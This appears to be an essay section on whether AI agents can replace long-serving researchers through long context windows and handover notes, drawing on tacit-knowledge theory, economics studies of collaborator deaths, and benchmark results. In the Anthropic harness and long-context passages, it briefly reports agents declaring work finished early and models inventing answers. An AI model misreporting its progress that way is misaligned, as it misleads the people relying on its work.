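The boundaries between kinds of tacit knowledge are unclear. According to Taber, Collins counts laboratory craft that sometimes spreads only when people move as collective knowledge. Yet the knowledge about silk thread and short suspensions looks relational in hindsight, since a few sentences are enough to pass it on. Often nobody can tell which kind a piece of knowledge is until someone manages to write it down.

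None of these studies observed machine learning researchers, so Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge can be applied to them only by analogy. Somatic knowledge matters least, because the work requires almost no manual skill.

Knowing why a module must not be touched is relational tacit knowledge. The forum essay *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, by a programmer with nearly 15 years of experience, describes a part of a codebase that needs changing, but colleagues have tried three times and failed spectacularly, so the team has learned to live with its limitations. One line in a file could warn an agent not to change the code, and a few more lines about what went wrong would help the agent tell when the warning no longer applied.

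Reading a loss curve seems to rely on somatic knowledge. A senior colleague who glances at a curve and suspects a problem with the data resembles the physicist looking at his band of grease. But software stores the curve exactly, and the group can also record what turned out to be wrong with the run. A model might learn to connect curves with diagnoses from enough of these pairs, as ChatGPT learned Lee's style. The knowledge would then be relational in practice, even if no expert can state it. The diagnosis is more likely to be missing than the curve, since people who have fixed a run tend to start the next one without writing down what was wrong.

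Knowing which result to distrust is partly relational too. A note can record that a test set overlaps with the training data, or that one machine corrupts its output. How much evidence to demand, or how long to keep trying when a reported result won't repeat, is harder to write down. For the Glasgow group, both depended on what they thought of Checkhov. Had he been a stranger, twenty failed suspensions would have been a good reason to disbelieve him. An agent with only the published papers would have seen one laboratory reporting high values and several that couldn't reproduce them.

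Choosing among ten ideas draws most on collective tacit knowledge. Some of what a researcher uses to choose could be written in a file, such as what the group wants, how much computing power it has and which ideas it has already dropped. The rest is a sense of what people in the field find interesting, what they are tired of and what would convince them. Researchers pick up much of this in conversation, but some of it must also be available in published text, since ideas were not the main problem for the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

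Judging by these examples, premise 2 is too strong. A safer version is that people don't write down much of this knowledge, and often can't tell beforehand which parts a newcomer will need. This is enough to support the prediction that people will stay involved for some years, but it gives little support to the claim that AI can't automate research without continual learning.

### What a code repository records

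Work done wholly in code leaves far better records than work done by hand. The Russian book gave the Glasgow physicists a description of the apparatus, whereas a machine learning researcher can send a colleague the program, data and settings, which is more like sending the apparatus itself. Collins lists this kind of packaging as one way a difficult experiment becomes routine, because the next user no longer needs the skill. Two copies of an experiment may still give different results because of random starting values, hardware or library versions, but researchers can record those too. Coding agents add to the record because their transcripts include commands from unsuccessful attempts, at least until the software deletes them.

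A newcomer can learn from all this what people did, but much less about why they did it or what they decided against. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* lists things that rarely reach the code, including the reason for an odd design, a decision made in an in-person meeting, and the knowledge that a useful change would start a quarrel with another team. Similarly, if a research group discusses an idea for ten minutes and drops it, nobody writes any code, so the repository has no record that anyone considered it.

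The essay argues that experienced workers probably could not fix this by writing everything down. They would need many millions of words and would still leave out things they had never consciously thought about but would think of when a task required them. Better models might guess some of the missing reasons from the code's full history and the tickets that describe each task, but the essay suggests this is still far off.

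A commenter on the essay objects that its argument seems to prove too much. If all but one of a dozen experienced engineers left a company, it would hire replacements and ask the remaining engineer to help them learn the system. Nobody would call this impossible, the commenter argues, even though the old meetings and unwritten reasons are as inaccessible to the new hires as they are to an agent. The author agrees that it would be possible, but expects most companies to struggle severely and says recovery might take two years.

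This reply seems fair, but it leaves open what the replacements do in those two years. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, ezyang describes how a senior engineer starts on a large project by reading code and documents, talking to people, asking questions, following colleagues who are on call and doing small starter tasks. Some knowledge comes only with time, such as the experience of releasing a feature. This is close to what worked for the laser and the sapphire, where people learned through contact with others and then practised.

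Agents can do a fair amount of this within a session, but they differ from human scientists in what they retain afterwards. The physicist who went from Glasgow to Stanford could make the measurement there because he had kept what he learned. A present-day agent that had spent that week beside Checkhov would have left with only its notes. It could have written down the silk, the short loop and the lard, along with an instruction to keep adjusting for days before accepting a value. To record the right amount of grease, it would have needed to photograph the thread on every run and file each photograph with the Q from that run.

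## How research output depends on experience and stable teams

The week beside Checkhov clearly helped the Glasgow physicists a lot, but we can't tell from one crystal how much accumulated experience helps researchers in general. We can't measure this by comparing old teams with new ones either. Good teams tend to stay together, and people leave collaborations that have run out of ideas, so stable teams would look better even if experience made no difference.

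Economists get around this by studying collaborations that ended because someone died. An early and unexpected death rarely has anything to do with how well the joint work was going, so it serves as a natural experiment, an event that separates people almost at random. Economists measure how the survivors' output changes after the death, then subtract the change over the same years among similar researchers whose collaborators lived. If the survivors' output falls by 12 percent and the comparison group's falls by 4 percent as its members age, the death accounts for a loss of about 8 percentage points.

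### When a star scientist dies

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 10,349 elite American life scientists by their funding, citations, patents and prizes. Of these, 112 had died suddenly, at 67 or younger, while still doing research. They followed 5,267 medical school faculty members who had written papers with one of the 112, and matched 96 percent of them with a scientist whose elite coauthor was still alive.

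After a star's death, the coauthors' rate of publication, weighted by how often each journal is cited, fell by about 8 percent compared with the matched scientists. Part of the drop came from papers the pair could no longer write together, but the rate still fell by about 5 percent when the economists counted only papers written with other people. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and the rate never recovered.

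Losing someone who knew the project doesn't explain this well, because most of these coauthors had no current project with the star to disrupt. The average pair had published its last joint paper more than nine years before the death, and at least half of the pairs had written only one paper together. Coauthors who had worked with the star in the three years before the death did only slightly worse than the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

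Azoulay and his colleagues found little evidence that the coauthors' losses came from losing a star's access to money and useful contacts. If they had, the coauthors of well-connected stars should have lost most. But the loss was not clearly larger for coauthors of stars who had sat on the panels that award federal health research grants, stars at the centre of the collaboration network, or stars with exceptionally large grants of their own. It was also not clearly larger for former trainees, who might have relied on a mentor's protection. The economists say they could not test every kind of influence, such as a star's influence over journal editors.

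Overlap in research topics mattered more. Adding up the coefficients in Azoulay and colleagues' results gives a decline of about 17 percent for the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and about 6 percent for the rest. (The paper quotes 12.2 percent for the first group, but that is only their additional loss.) The difference is barely statistically significant, but it is consistent with another result, that coauthors of the most heavily cited stars lost more. Working at the same institution as the star made no detectable difference. The economists conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas for their field.

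This is a real dependence on other people, but it is only loosely connected to project context. An agent that remembered every experiment it had run would still lack the new ideas the dead scientist would have contributed.

### What inventors build up together

The inventors in a second study are more like the people on an ordinary research project. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) combined American tax and patent records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched these inventors with living ones who had the same birth year and number of patent applications, then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who had died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches. The records don't give the cause of death, so some of the deaths may have followed a long illness, but the results held when they left out people who had ever claimed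 a tax deduction for high medical expenses.

Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4 percent less than they otherwise would have. Their patent count, weighted by how often later patents cited each one, was 15 percent lower. That is a large effect for the loss of one colleague, given that the average pair had applied for fewer than two patents together.

The tax records also show who worked for the same employer, which helps identify what the survivors lost. Colleagues at the same firm who had never invented anything with the dead person did no worse afterwards, and produced slightly more patents. Co-inventors who worked for a different organisation lost about as much as those at the same firm. So the loss was specific to the people who had worked together, rather than a loss of the firm's general know-how or a disruption to its laboratory. Across all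 the years after the death, the survivors' patent count fell by about 9 percent, but by only about 3 percent when the economists excluded patents shared with the dead inventor, so most of the decline was in joint work that never happened.

Two inventors might work well together because they suited each other from the start, or because they learned to work together over several projects. Only the second explanation involves learning from experience. If the initial match mattered most, inventors surrounded by many others in their specialty should have recovered better after losing a partner, since they could find another good match more easily. They did find new partners sooner, but their losses were just as large.

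The loss also grew with the time since the pair's first joint patent application. Four more years roughly doubled the loss, and the effect of each extra year showed no sign of levelling off. Jaravel and colleagues do not call this part of their analysis causal, since pairs that started early may differ from other pairs in ways the records don't show. Still, this result is the best evidence in either death study that good research depends on something people build up over time (premise 1).

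Partners may build up more than knowledge, though. Those who expect to invent together again have a reason to do their share of the work, and the economists found some support for this explanation too. Trust and motivation may therefore account for part of the 15 percent. Better memory would not give an agent that part of the benefit, and an agent may not need it.

Dismissals and bankruptcies, like deaths, can separate collaborators. Fabian Waldinger studied scientists whose Jewish coauthors the Nazi government dismissed. He estimated that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a researcher's publications by 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But past collaborators often moved to a new firm together,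 and those who did became more productive. What a team has learned can therefore survive its employer's bankruptcy if another firm hires the whole team.

### Experience that stays at the workplace

The death studies examine what people lose when a partner dies. Other research can compare the same person's work in different places, as with heart surgeons who operate at more than one hospital. According to Healthcare Economist (2009), Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano found in 2006 that a surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of procedures the surgeon had recently done there, but procedures at other hospitals made no significant difference.

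Surgeons' results at a hospital were more closely tied to how much they operated there than to how much they operated elsewhere, which suggests that practice does more than improve general surgical skill. Huckman and Pisano offer preliminary evidence that the difference comes from familiarity with a particular hospital's resources. However, a hospital may send more patients to surgeons who already do well there, in which case good results partly explain the number of operations.

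Part of what surgeons learn from experience is probably how to work with particular colleagues. *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* examines insurance claims for two heart procedures on Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65. It measures how much the doctor who performed the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. An increase of one standard deviation in this shared experience, roughly the difference between a typical team and a fairly experienced one, reduced deaths within 30 days by 10 to 14 percent. An earlier draft gives the usual death rates for the procedures as 5 and 6 percent, so the reduction amounts to between five and eight lives saved per thousand patients.

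The nearest equivalent in software comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In 2025 it gave outside contractors some issues (reported bugs and requested changes) from its own code repository, and they took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

This gap is far bigger than the 15 percent in the patent study, but the two figures measure different things. Each surviving inventor had lost one partner but still knew all of their own work, while the contractors arrived knowing almost nothing about the code. The inventors also had eight years to adjust before the 15 percent estimate, whereas the contractors' figure comes from their first encounter with the problem.

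METR's comparison covers only a small number of issues at one organisation, and the maintainers may have been faster for reasons other than context, such as being better programmers or having taken on the issues that suited them. It also didn't measure how long newcomers stay slow, which would require keeping the contractors on for several months and tracking the gap. A gap that lasted a year would be much better evidence for Patel and Lee than one that mostly closed within a week, which would mean the contractors had mainly needed to read the code and ask a few questions. These were also coding tasks, for which the repository contains much of what a newcomer needs to know.

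### How quickly organisations forget

An organisation can lose what it has learned even if nobody leaves. Economists first noticed this in manufacturing. The hours needed to build a ship or an aircraft fall as a factory builds more of them, but some of that improvement is lost if the factory slows down or stops.

A simple model treats experience as a stock that leaks. In any month *t*, the factory has some effective experience *E*. It keeps a fraction *δ* of that until the next month, and adds the month's output *q*:

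*E*(*t* + 1) = *δE*(*t*) + *q*(*t*)

If *δ* is 1, the factory keeps all of its accumulated experience. If *δ* is 0.9, it loses a tenth of that experience every month and has to keep producing to stop the total from shrinking.

In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated how quickly experience was lost at the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post relaying César Hidalgo's account of the research, puts the loss at 15 to 25 percent a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped work would lose half its experience in about two and a half to four months. Argote and her coauthors could not attribute much of the loss to worker turnover.

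Those estimates were probably much too high. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the National Archives and found far less forgetting. According to the blog post, his range is 3 to 6 percent a month, and a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6 percent a month, but at 3 percent it would take nearly two years. Because better data on the same shipyards changed the estimate so much, a precise rate of forgetting should not be given great weight.

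Losing half the stock of experience also reduces productivity only moderately. If each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed for a ship by 20 percent, a yard that loses half its experience can still build ships, but each one takes 25 percent more labour.

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* also found evidence of forgetting outside wartime, in the production of a commercial airliner, the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar. Both this case and the wartime one involve physical production, where some of the skill is manual, so they are a better guide to why weapons laboratories worried about stopping work than to what happens when a machine learning group leaves a codebase alone for six months. The code won't change in that time, but the group may forget why it was written that way.

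### From people to agents

None of these percentages measures how much an AI agent loses when its context window is cleared. That loss is milder than a death in one respect, because a new instance with the same weights can take over immediately, with the same general ability but no memory of the project. When an inventor dies, the surviving collaborator loses that person's skill and labour as well as the shared history, so the death studies may exaggerate the effect of clearing an agent's context.

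They could also understate it, because the surviving inventor remembers the joint work and can build on it alone. If only one agent has worked on a project and its session ends, no participant remembers the work, and the next instance has to reconstruct the whole history from files.

How much time a newcomer loses this way depends largely on how fast they can read. A human contractor may need a day to find their way around code that an agent can go through in minutes. Some of METR's 5-to-18-fold gap therefore comes from slow human reading, and an agent with the same gaps in its knowledge would lose much less time wherever the missing information is in the repository. It might still do badly when the information isn't there. Naur's second group of compiler programmers had plenty of time to read the documentation, and still proposed changes that would have ruined the design.

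Companies also can't copy an experienced person. If they want ten people who know a project well, they have to wait for ten people to learn it, and any of them may leave. But a research group that has spent a month building up a useful agent session can save the history and start ten new sessions from it, as long as the history fits in the context window. The group would pay for the month of learning only once. A saved history also doesn't fade as a shipyard's experience does, though someone may delete it or the project may change so much that the history becomes misleading.

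The human evidence therefore supports the premise that context matters (premise 1) much better than the premise that nothing can replace it (premise 4). The survivors had no searchable record of everything their partner had tried, and no copy of the partner. For teams that moved together after a bankruptcy, keeping the same people was the only reliable way to keep their shared experience. Developers of AI agents have other methods, such as searchable records and copying the agent, and whether these can replace context has to be tested on agents.

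Some evidence suggests that a lack of history can also help. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examines the research fields of 452 star life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published much less in those fields, as one would expect from the earlier study. But the number of articles by people who had never collaborated with the star rose by 8.6 percent on average, and an unusually large share of these extra articles became highly cited. Many of these outsiders had not previously worked in the field. Their lack of context didn't stop them from doing good research there, and fresh AI instances might sometimes have the same advantage over an agent that has spent months on one approach. However, the outsiders were still trained scientists, and they could learn the field as they worked in it.

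## Long context windows as a substitute for months of experience

Copying an agent's saved history works only while the history fits in the context window. If the window held six months of work, an agent could begin each day with everything it had read, tried and concluded since the project began, and nobody would need to change its weights.

This reply also addresses the hunches that Lee argues an agent can't write into its files, because a large enough window makes a handover unnecessary. A model's next output depends on its weights and the text in its window, so loading the same text into the same model restores nearly the same internal state, including any half-formed hunch the text had produced. For this to work, the saved transcript has to include the model's own reasoning.

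### How many tokens six months takes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, has estimated how many tokens a year of experience amounts to. It assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day, or about three papers, and thinks for six hours a day at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute. The thinking comes to 45,000 words, or another 60,000 tokens. Epoch rounds the daily total up to 100,000 tokens and counts 360 days, which gives roughly 35 million tokens a year (36 million before rounding). Six months comes to 18 million tokens, or about 12.5 million if the researcher takes weekends and holidays off.

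A screen recording takes far more tokens than text. At 250 tokens an image and two images a second, 1 million tokens would hold just over half an hour. Epoch's estimate that 10 billion tokens would hold eight months of computer use assumes the recording runs day and night. For someone who works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, 10 billion tokens would last nearly three years. Six months of work on that schedule would take about 1.8 billion tokens, a hundred times the text estimate.

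The text estimate is probably too low for a person, because it treats thought as inner speech and leaves out everything people learn by looking. For example, a colleague can glance at a loss curve and suspect the data without reading or talking to herself. The estimate from the screen recording is too high, because most images of a screen are nearly identical to the one before.

An agent's experience, unlike a person's, already consists of tokens, but agents also get through text much faster than people do. The training run in the earlier example diverged after 40,000 steps. At 50 tokens per step, its log alone would fill 2 million tokens. Even an agent with an enormous window would have to choose what to read, and it might skip the part that matters. The window also can't include a conversation in the corridor unless someone records it. Epoch acknowledges that companies would need to build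 systems to capture this kind of context.

### The memory behind a long context

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier tokens into the token that the model is processing. The layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of each token so far, and the better the match, the more of that token's value *v* it takes:

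output = Σ *wᵢvᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is proportional to exp(*q* · *kᵢ* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of a key, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when new tokens arrive, so the software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. This lets a model reread its context without processing it all again.

The cache is much larger than the text it comes from. As an illustration, take a model with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values). Each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. Counting one key and one value, a token needs

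2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB, for a few letters of text. The makers of leading models don't generally publish these dimensions, so real figures may differ a good deal.

Rereading costs money as well as memory. An agent typically sends a new request each time a command returns a result, and each request covers the whole context. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, an announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, or $1 if they are already in a cache. Applying the cached price to the histories above gives these figures:

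| Contents of the window | Tokens | Cache | Cost of rereading, per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full window today | 1 million | 0.33 TB | $1 |
| Six months of reading and thought | 18 million | 5.9 TB | $18 |
| A year of reading and thought | 36 million | 11.8 TB | $36 |
| Six months of screen recording | 1.8 billion | 590 TB | $1,800 |

The cache for a year of text would fill 41 chips with 288 GB of memory each, not counting the model itself. At $36 a request, the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent would pay for 83 requests, with nothing left for the agent's replies. The true price would probably be higher, because ordinary attention requires more computation for each new token as the context grows.

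Instances that start from the same history can share a cache, so a thousand of them could work from one 12 TB copy. That is 12 GB each, plus whatever each one needs for its own recent work. All of them must run the same model, because keys and values computed with one set of weights don't work with another. When a new model came out, the group would have to process the history again, which would cost about $450 for a year of text at the forum post's price of $12.50 per million tokens written to the cache.

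Newer designs shrink the cache or read less of it. Storing each number in one byte would cut the year's cache to about 6 TB. Then compressing the 2,048 numbers that each layer keeps for a token into 512 would cut it to about 1.5 TB. Sparse attention reduces computation by having the model consult only a selected part of the context for each new token, but the rest must stay in storage if the model might need it later. Both methods risk dropping a detail that nobody knew would matter, such as a failed restart from four months ago. A laboratory could also compress the experience into the weights, where it would take up no cache.

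None of this makes it impossible to hold a year of text in context, but it helps explain why companies hesitate to offer windows that large. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it cost too much to run. In AINews' *Context Drought*, a podcast conversation, the speakers cite physical constraints and bet informally that windows won't go meaningfully above 1 million tokens, though better compression could prove them wrong.

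### Window sizes since 2023

Epoch AI found that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. Google's PaLM 2 had a window of about 8,000 tokens in May 2023, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had one of 10 million in April 2025. At that rate, the longest window would have passed a billion tokens by September 2026, enough to hold several months of screen recording.

But Lee wrote in May 2026 that the limit for leading models had stayed around 1 million tokens for a couple of years. The two accounts are consistent, because Epoch tracked the longest window of any model and its data end in June 2025. Gemini 1.5 Pro already had a 2-million-token window in May 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 launched with 400,000 tokens, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has 1,050,000. So a leading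 model today can hold about ten days of experience for Epoch's hypothetical researcher. Lee adds that developers try to stay well below the maximum, partly because of cost and partly because models do worse as the window fills.

### How much of the window a model can use

The advertised size of a context window is only the amount of text a model will accept. Epoch AI estimated the longest input at which each model still reached 80 percent accuracy on two long-context tests. For Llama 4 Scout, which has a 10-million-token window, that length was 464 tokens, less than a page. For the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was about 877,000. These estimates are noisy. Across four releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro in less than three months, they went from about 123,000 to 14,000, then 26,000, then 877,000.

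People call the decline in reliability with input length "context rot". Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) isolated the effect of length by keeping the question and answer fixed and adding irrelevant text around them. All 18 models became less reliable as the input grew. They declined faster when the question resembled the answer less closely, and they did worse when the text contained near-misses, such as the best writing advice from a college professor when the question asked for the best from a college classmate. Chroma has an interest in this result because it works on retrieval (software that picks out relevant passages so that the model needn't read everything).

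Near-identical records are a particular worry for research. A project's history may contain twenty restarts that differ in one setting, and an agent that mixes up two of them will confidently draw the wrong conclusion.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) also reports that five models did worse on long inputs, even when they could retrieve every relevant fact and the experimenters had removed all distractions. Shortening the context reduced the problem. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents, and the median model's accuracy was 10.4 percentage points lower at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B invented answers about things that weren't in the documents 42 percent of the time at the shorter length and 54 percent at the longer. A research agent with the same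 fault might report the outcome of an experiment nobody had run. One of the 26 models showed no decline, so the problem isn't inevitable at those lengths.

The best models have since improved a lot, at least at finding information in long contexts. A common test, MRCR v2, gives the model a long conversation containing several similar requests and asks it to reproduce the reply to one of them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that at 1 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.3 percent in Google's own evaluation in November 2025, according to R&D World. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 96.3 percent on the version with eight similar requests, for inputs between 512,000 and 1 million tokens, compared with 73.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison thinks OpenAI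 may have overcome one of the long-standing problems with long contexts.

The companies produced these scores themselves, and R&D World warns that changes in the test make some of them hard to compare. Newer models also don't always score higher. According to All Things How, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports 32.2 percent at 1 million tokens, down from 78.3 percent for Opus 4.6, although the newer model was better at coding. Still, context rot is a weaker objection than it was in 2025. By these scores, GPT-6 Astra comes close to removing it for histories of up to a million tokens, though context rot isn't the only obstacle.

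But MRCR prompts specify exactly what to find, while an agent facing a new failure has to recognise on its own that something from March is relevant.

A complete history can also make an agent perform worse. Epoch AI reports that models managing a simulated vending machine business in a test called Vending-Bench sometimes "derail" and lose large sums well before the context window is full. In ordinary use, models can focus so heavily on earlier mistakes in a conversation that people give up and start a new one. A researcher who has spent four months on a wrong idea may also struggle to move past it, but she can't clear her memory.

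### Recall and skill

A model that could find anything in its context window would have excellent recall. Patel's editors could also handle a new episode better because they had worked on the previous fifty, even though none of the fifty contained the answer. For long context to replace months of experience, in-context learning has to produce this kind of skill too.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn unfamiliar material from context and apply it. Experts wrote 500 contexts, which included the laws of a fictional country, an invented programming language and experimental data, and set 1,899 tasks based on them. One model tested without the context solved under 1 percent of the tasks. With the context, ten models solved an average of 17.2 percent, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. The inputs averaged about 10,400 tokens, a hundredth of a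 large window, so a longer window would not have helped.

The models did worst, averaging 11.8 percent, on tasks where they had to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment. These tasks are the most like research, so the low score seems to support Lee. But GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 percent of the tasks based on experimental data, which is above its overall average. The poor result came from the tasks based on observational records and simulations.

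CL-bench is also scored strictly. Its tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, and a model gets no credit for a task unless it meets all of them. A model that met each requirement 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 43 percent of the tasks. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76 percent of the requirements but completed 22.6 percent of the tasks. In 281 cases it failed by a single requirement. Three-quarters of those misses were violations of a local rule. For example, a manual might require an exact warning label whenever an event number is missing from a log, and a model could notice the missing number but leave out the label. The rest were mostly missing facts or unclear cases.

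Nearly all of these rules were in the context, but fewer than a quarter could be inferred from the user's question. This is another example of Collins's mismatched salience. A larger window therefore wouldn't fully solve the problem of the lost instruction, because the agent might still break the rule about the shared data loader even if the rule stayed in its context.

Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for searching the context, reorganising it or checking the answer, and none improved on giving GPT-5.1 the whole context by more than one percentage point. Having the model list the local rules first, then answer, check its draft against the list and repair it raised the score to 28.1 percent. The lists covered 94 percent of the rules that the graders used, so the model could usually find the rules when asked, and finding them was evidently only part of the difficulty.

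ARC-AGI-3 provides stronger evidence of skill because it uses unfamiliar games whose rules aren't written anywhere, so players have to work them out by playing and can't rely on recall. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, praises how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments. Systems using plain in-context learning also hold the top two places on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which scores improvement over a sequence of tasks.

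Four months before Astra's release, Lee wrote that a model with frozen weights has a greatly reduced capacity to learn new patterns. The ARC-AGI-3 result makes that hard to defend as a general claim. A model can acquire some skill from context alone, and preserving its intermediate reasoning may help a lot, although the two versions of the software could differ in other ways. But these games are small and give quick feedback on each move, while a research project may give one ambiguous result after a week.

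A longer context also doesn't resolve Byrnes's doubt about deep chains of concepts, because it gives the model more material to use but no more layers to process it with.

Epoch AI suggests two possible ways for a model to work through some of the material in advance. An agent could use idle time to connect new experience with old and save the result in its context. Developers could also train the numbers in a key-value cache directly, so that the cache holds more of what the model learned than a text summary could. A model that loaded this cache would start with the results of earlier study as well as the material itself. Neither method has yet replaced a researcher's six months on a project.

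## Notes and handovers between short-lived AI instances

A series of short-lived AI instances could work on a six-month project without fitting it all in one context window, if each can hand its work over to the next. Each instance would read what earlier ones left, work for a few hours and write notes for the next. Many agents that run for days already work roughly this way. The open question is how much of a long-serving researcher's knowledge good notes can convey.

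### A different temporary worker each week

Lee makes his comparison with temporary staff quite favourable to notes. An agency sends an employer a different worker each week. Each worker is already trained in the profession and only has to learn what is particular to this job. At the end of the week, the worker spends several hours documenting what happened in well-organised notes that the next worker can search.

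Lee thinks this would suit receptionists, pharmacists and plumbers, who don't need to remember much between appointments. It would work badly where people get to know clients over years, or research a question for weeks before they have anything new to say. In jobs like these, catching up could take longer than the week each worker has.

Lee concedes that reading time matters much less for AI. A model can read a 100,000-word document in seconds, so its predecessor can leave very detailed notes.

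The remaining problem is knowledge that never gets into the notes. Lee quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that "your agent is just its files". Andreessen means this as praise, because an owner can replace the underlying language model and the agent keeps its memories. Lee takes it as confirming the worry that the files leave out hunches.

### How one session prepares the next

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, uses a similar picture of engineers working in shifts, each with no memory of the previous shift. (A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent.)

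Anthropic found two common failures when it had agents build a large web application from a short request over many context windows. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The agent in the next session had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the application to work again. Later in a project, an agent might see that much of the application already existed and declare the job finished.

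Anthropic's solution was to have a first agent set up the work for the others. Asked to build a copy of Anthropic's chat website, this agent expanded the request into a list of more than 200 features, with steps for testing each one, and marked them all as failing. It also wrote a script to set up the working environment, started a progress log and saved a first version of the files in Git, which records changes. Each later session reads the log and the Git history to see what has been done, works on one feature, leaves the code in good order and updates the log. According to AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic's team stored the feature list in JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

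A progress log covers the current state of the work and changes every session, while a file of standing instructions such as CLAUDE.md covers how to work on the project and changes slowly. Neither can hold everything, so the agent also needs a way to retrieve older details, such as the index that Claude Code loads for its notes.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a more thorough method, in which the software keeps a complete log of the session outside the context window. The agent can request any part of this log, such as the events just before a particular action. Anthropic's reason is that summarising or trimming a context requires irreversible choices about what to keep, and it is hard to know which tokens the agent will need later.

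People can also turn repeated mistakes into rules. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* recommends that when a problem recurs, people improve the agent's instructions or automatic checks to make it less likely. Agents can help by drafting rules from the patterns they find. For the diverging training run, the log might record how each restart ended. After several such entries, someone could add a rule to check the suspect layer before every restart, and later instances would benefit without reading the full log.

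A handover can work better than compaction, which summarises the session so that the same agent can continue. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, but clearing the context window and giving a fresh agent a structured handover did. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't finish early, so Anthropic dropped the handovers from a later version and ran one continuous session with compaction. How often an agent should start afresh therefore depends partly on the model, and advice written for one model may not apply to the next.

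### The case that notes are enough

Prosaic continual learning is the idea that notes, documentation and long context windows will provide most of the practical benefits of learning on the job, without a breakthrough in updating weights. At the end of each task, the model writes a few short memories, such as a company's preference for replies in German, and longer documentation of what it did and learned. The memories stay in the context window, and the documentation is saved to disk.

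A rough calculation suggests that space won't be the main problem. Suppose a model has a window of 1 million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the other half fills up in

500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By the time the notes fill the available space, the company may have a better model that can inherit and compress them. The estimate of how long the space will last is also pessimistic, since many memories could point to a document. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

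Deciding what to write is harder. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh instance wouldn't, which means distinguishing what it learned from its context from what was already in its weights. It then has to predict how another instance will interpret a short note. Current models are not very good at this, but companies could train them to do it. In one possible but untested scheme, a model would finish a task and write notes, and a new instance would then attempt further tasks with those notes. The training would reward good results across all the tasks and penalise long notes. A few of the later tasks would be unrelated to the first, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes.

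The case is persuasive for work like answering a company's phones, where tomorrow's calls resemble today's and it soon becomes clear whether a note was useful. In research, a detail from a failed restart in March may not matter until August, so the reward for training on the notes would arrive five months late. Companies could partly avoid the delay by training on finished projects, whose outcomes are already known, but they would need records of what the researchers did along the way.

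### Rereading the evidence behind a hunch

Lee's point about hunches holds even if notes improve, because an agent can't write down what it can't express. But a successor that has the evidence behind a hunch may not need the hunch itself.

Suppose an agent has read several logs from the diverging run and begins to suspect that bad data is the cause, but cannot say why. Its notes list the restarts and how they ended. A human colleague who took over could read the same logs and suspect nothing, because her experience is different. A new instance of the same model may well form the same suspicion if it reads the same logs in the same order, for the same reason that reloading a saved history can restore a hunch. In this respect, the new instance resembles last week's worker with no memory of the week more than it resembles Lee's new temporary worker.

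The match won't be perfect, because models usually generate text with some randomness. A research group could start several successors and see how many come to suspect the data.

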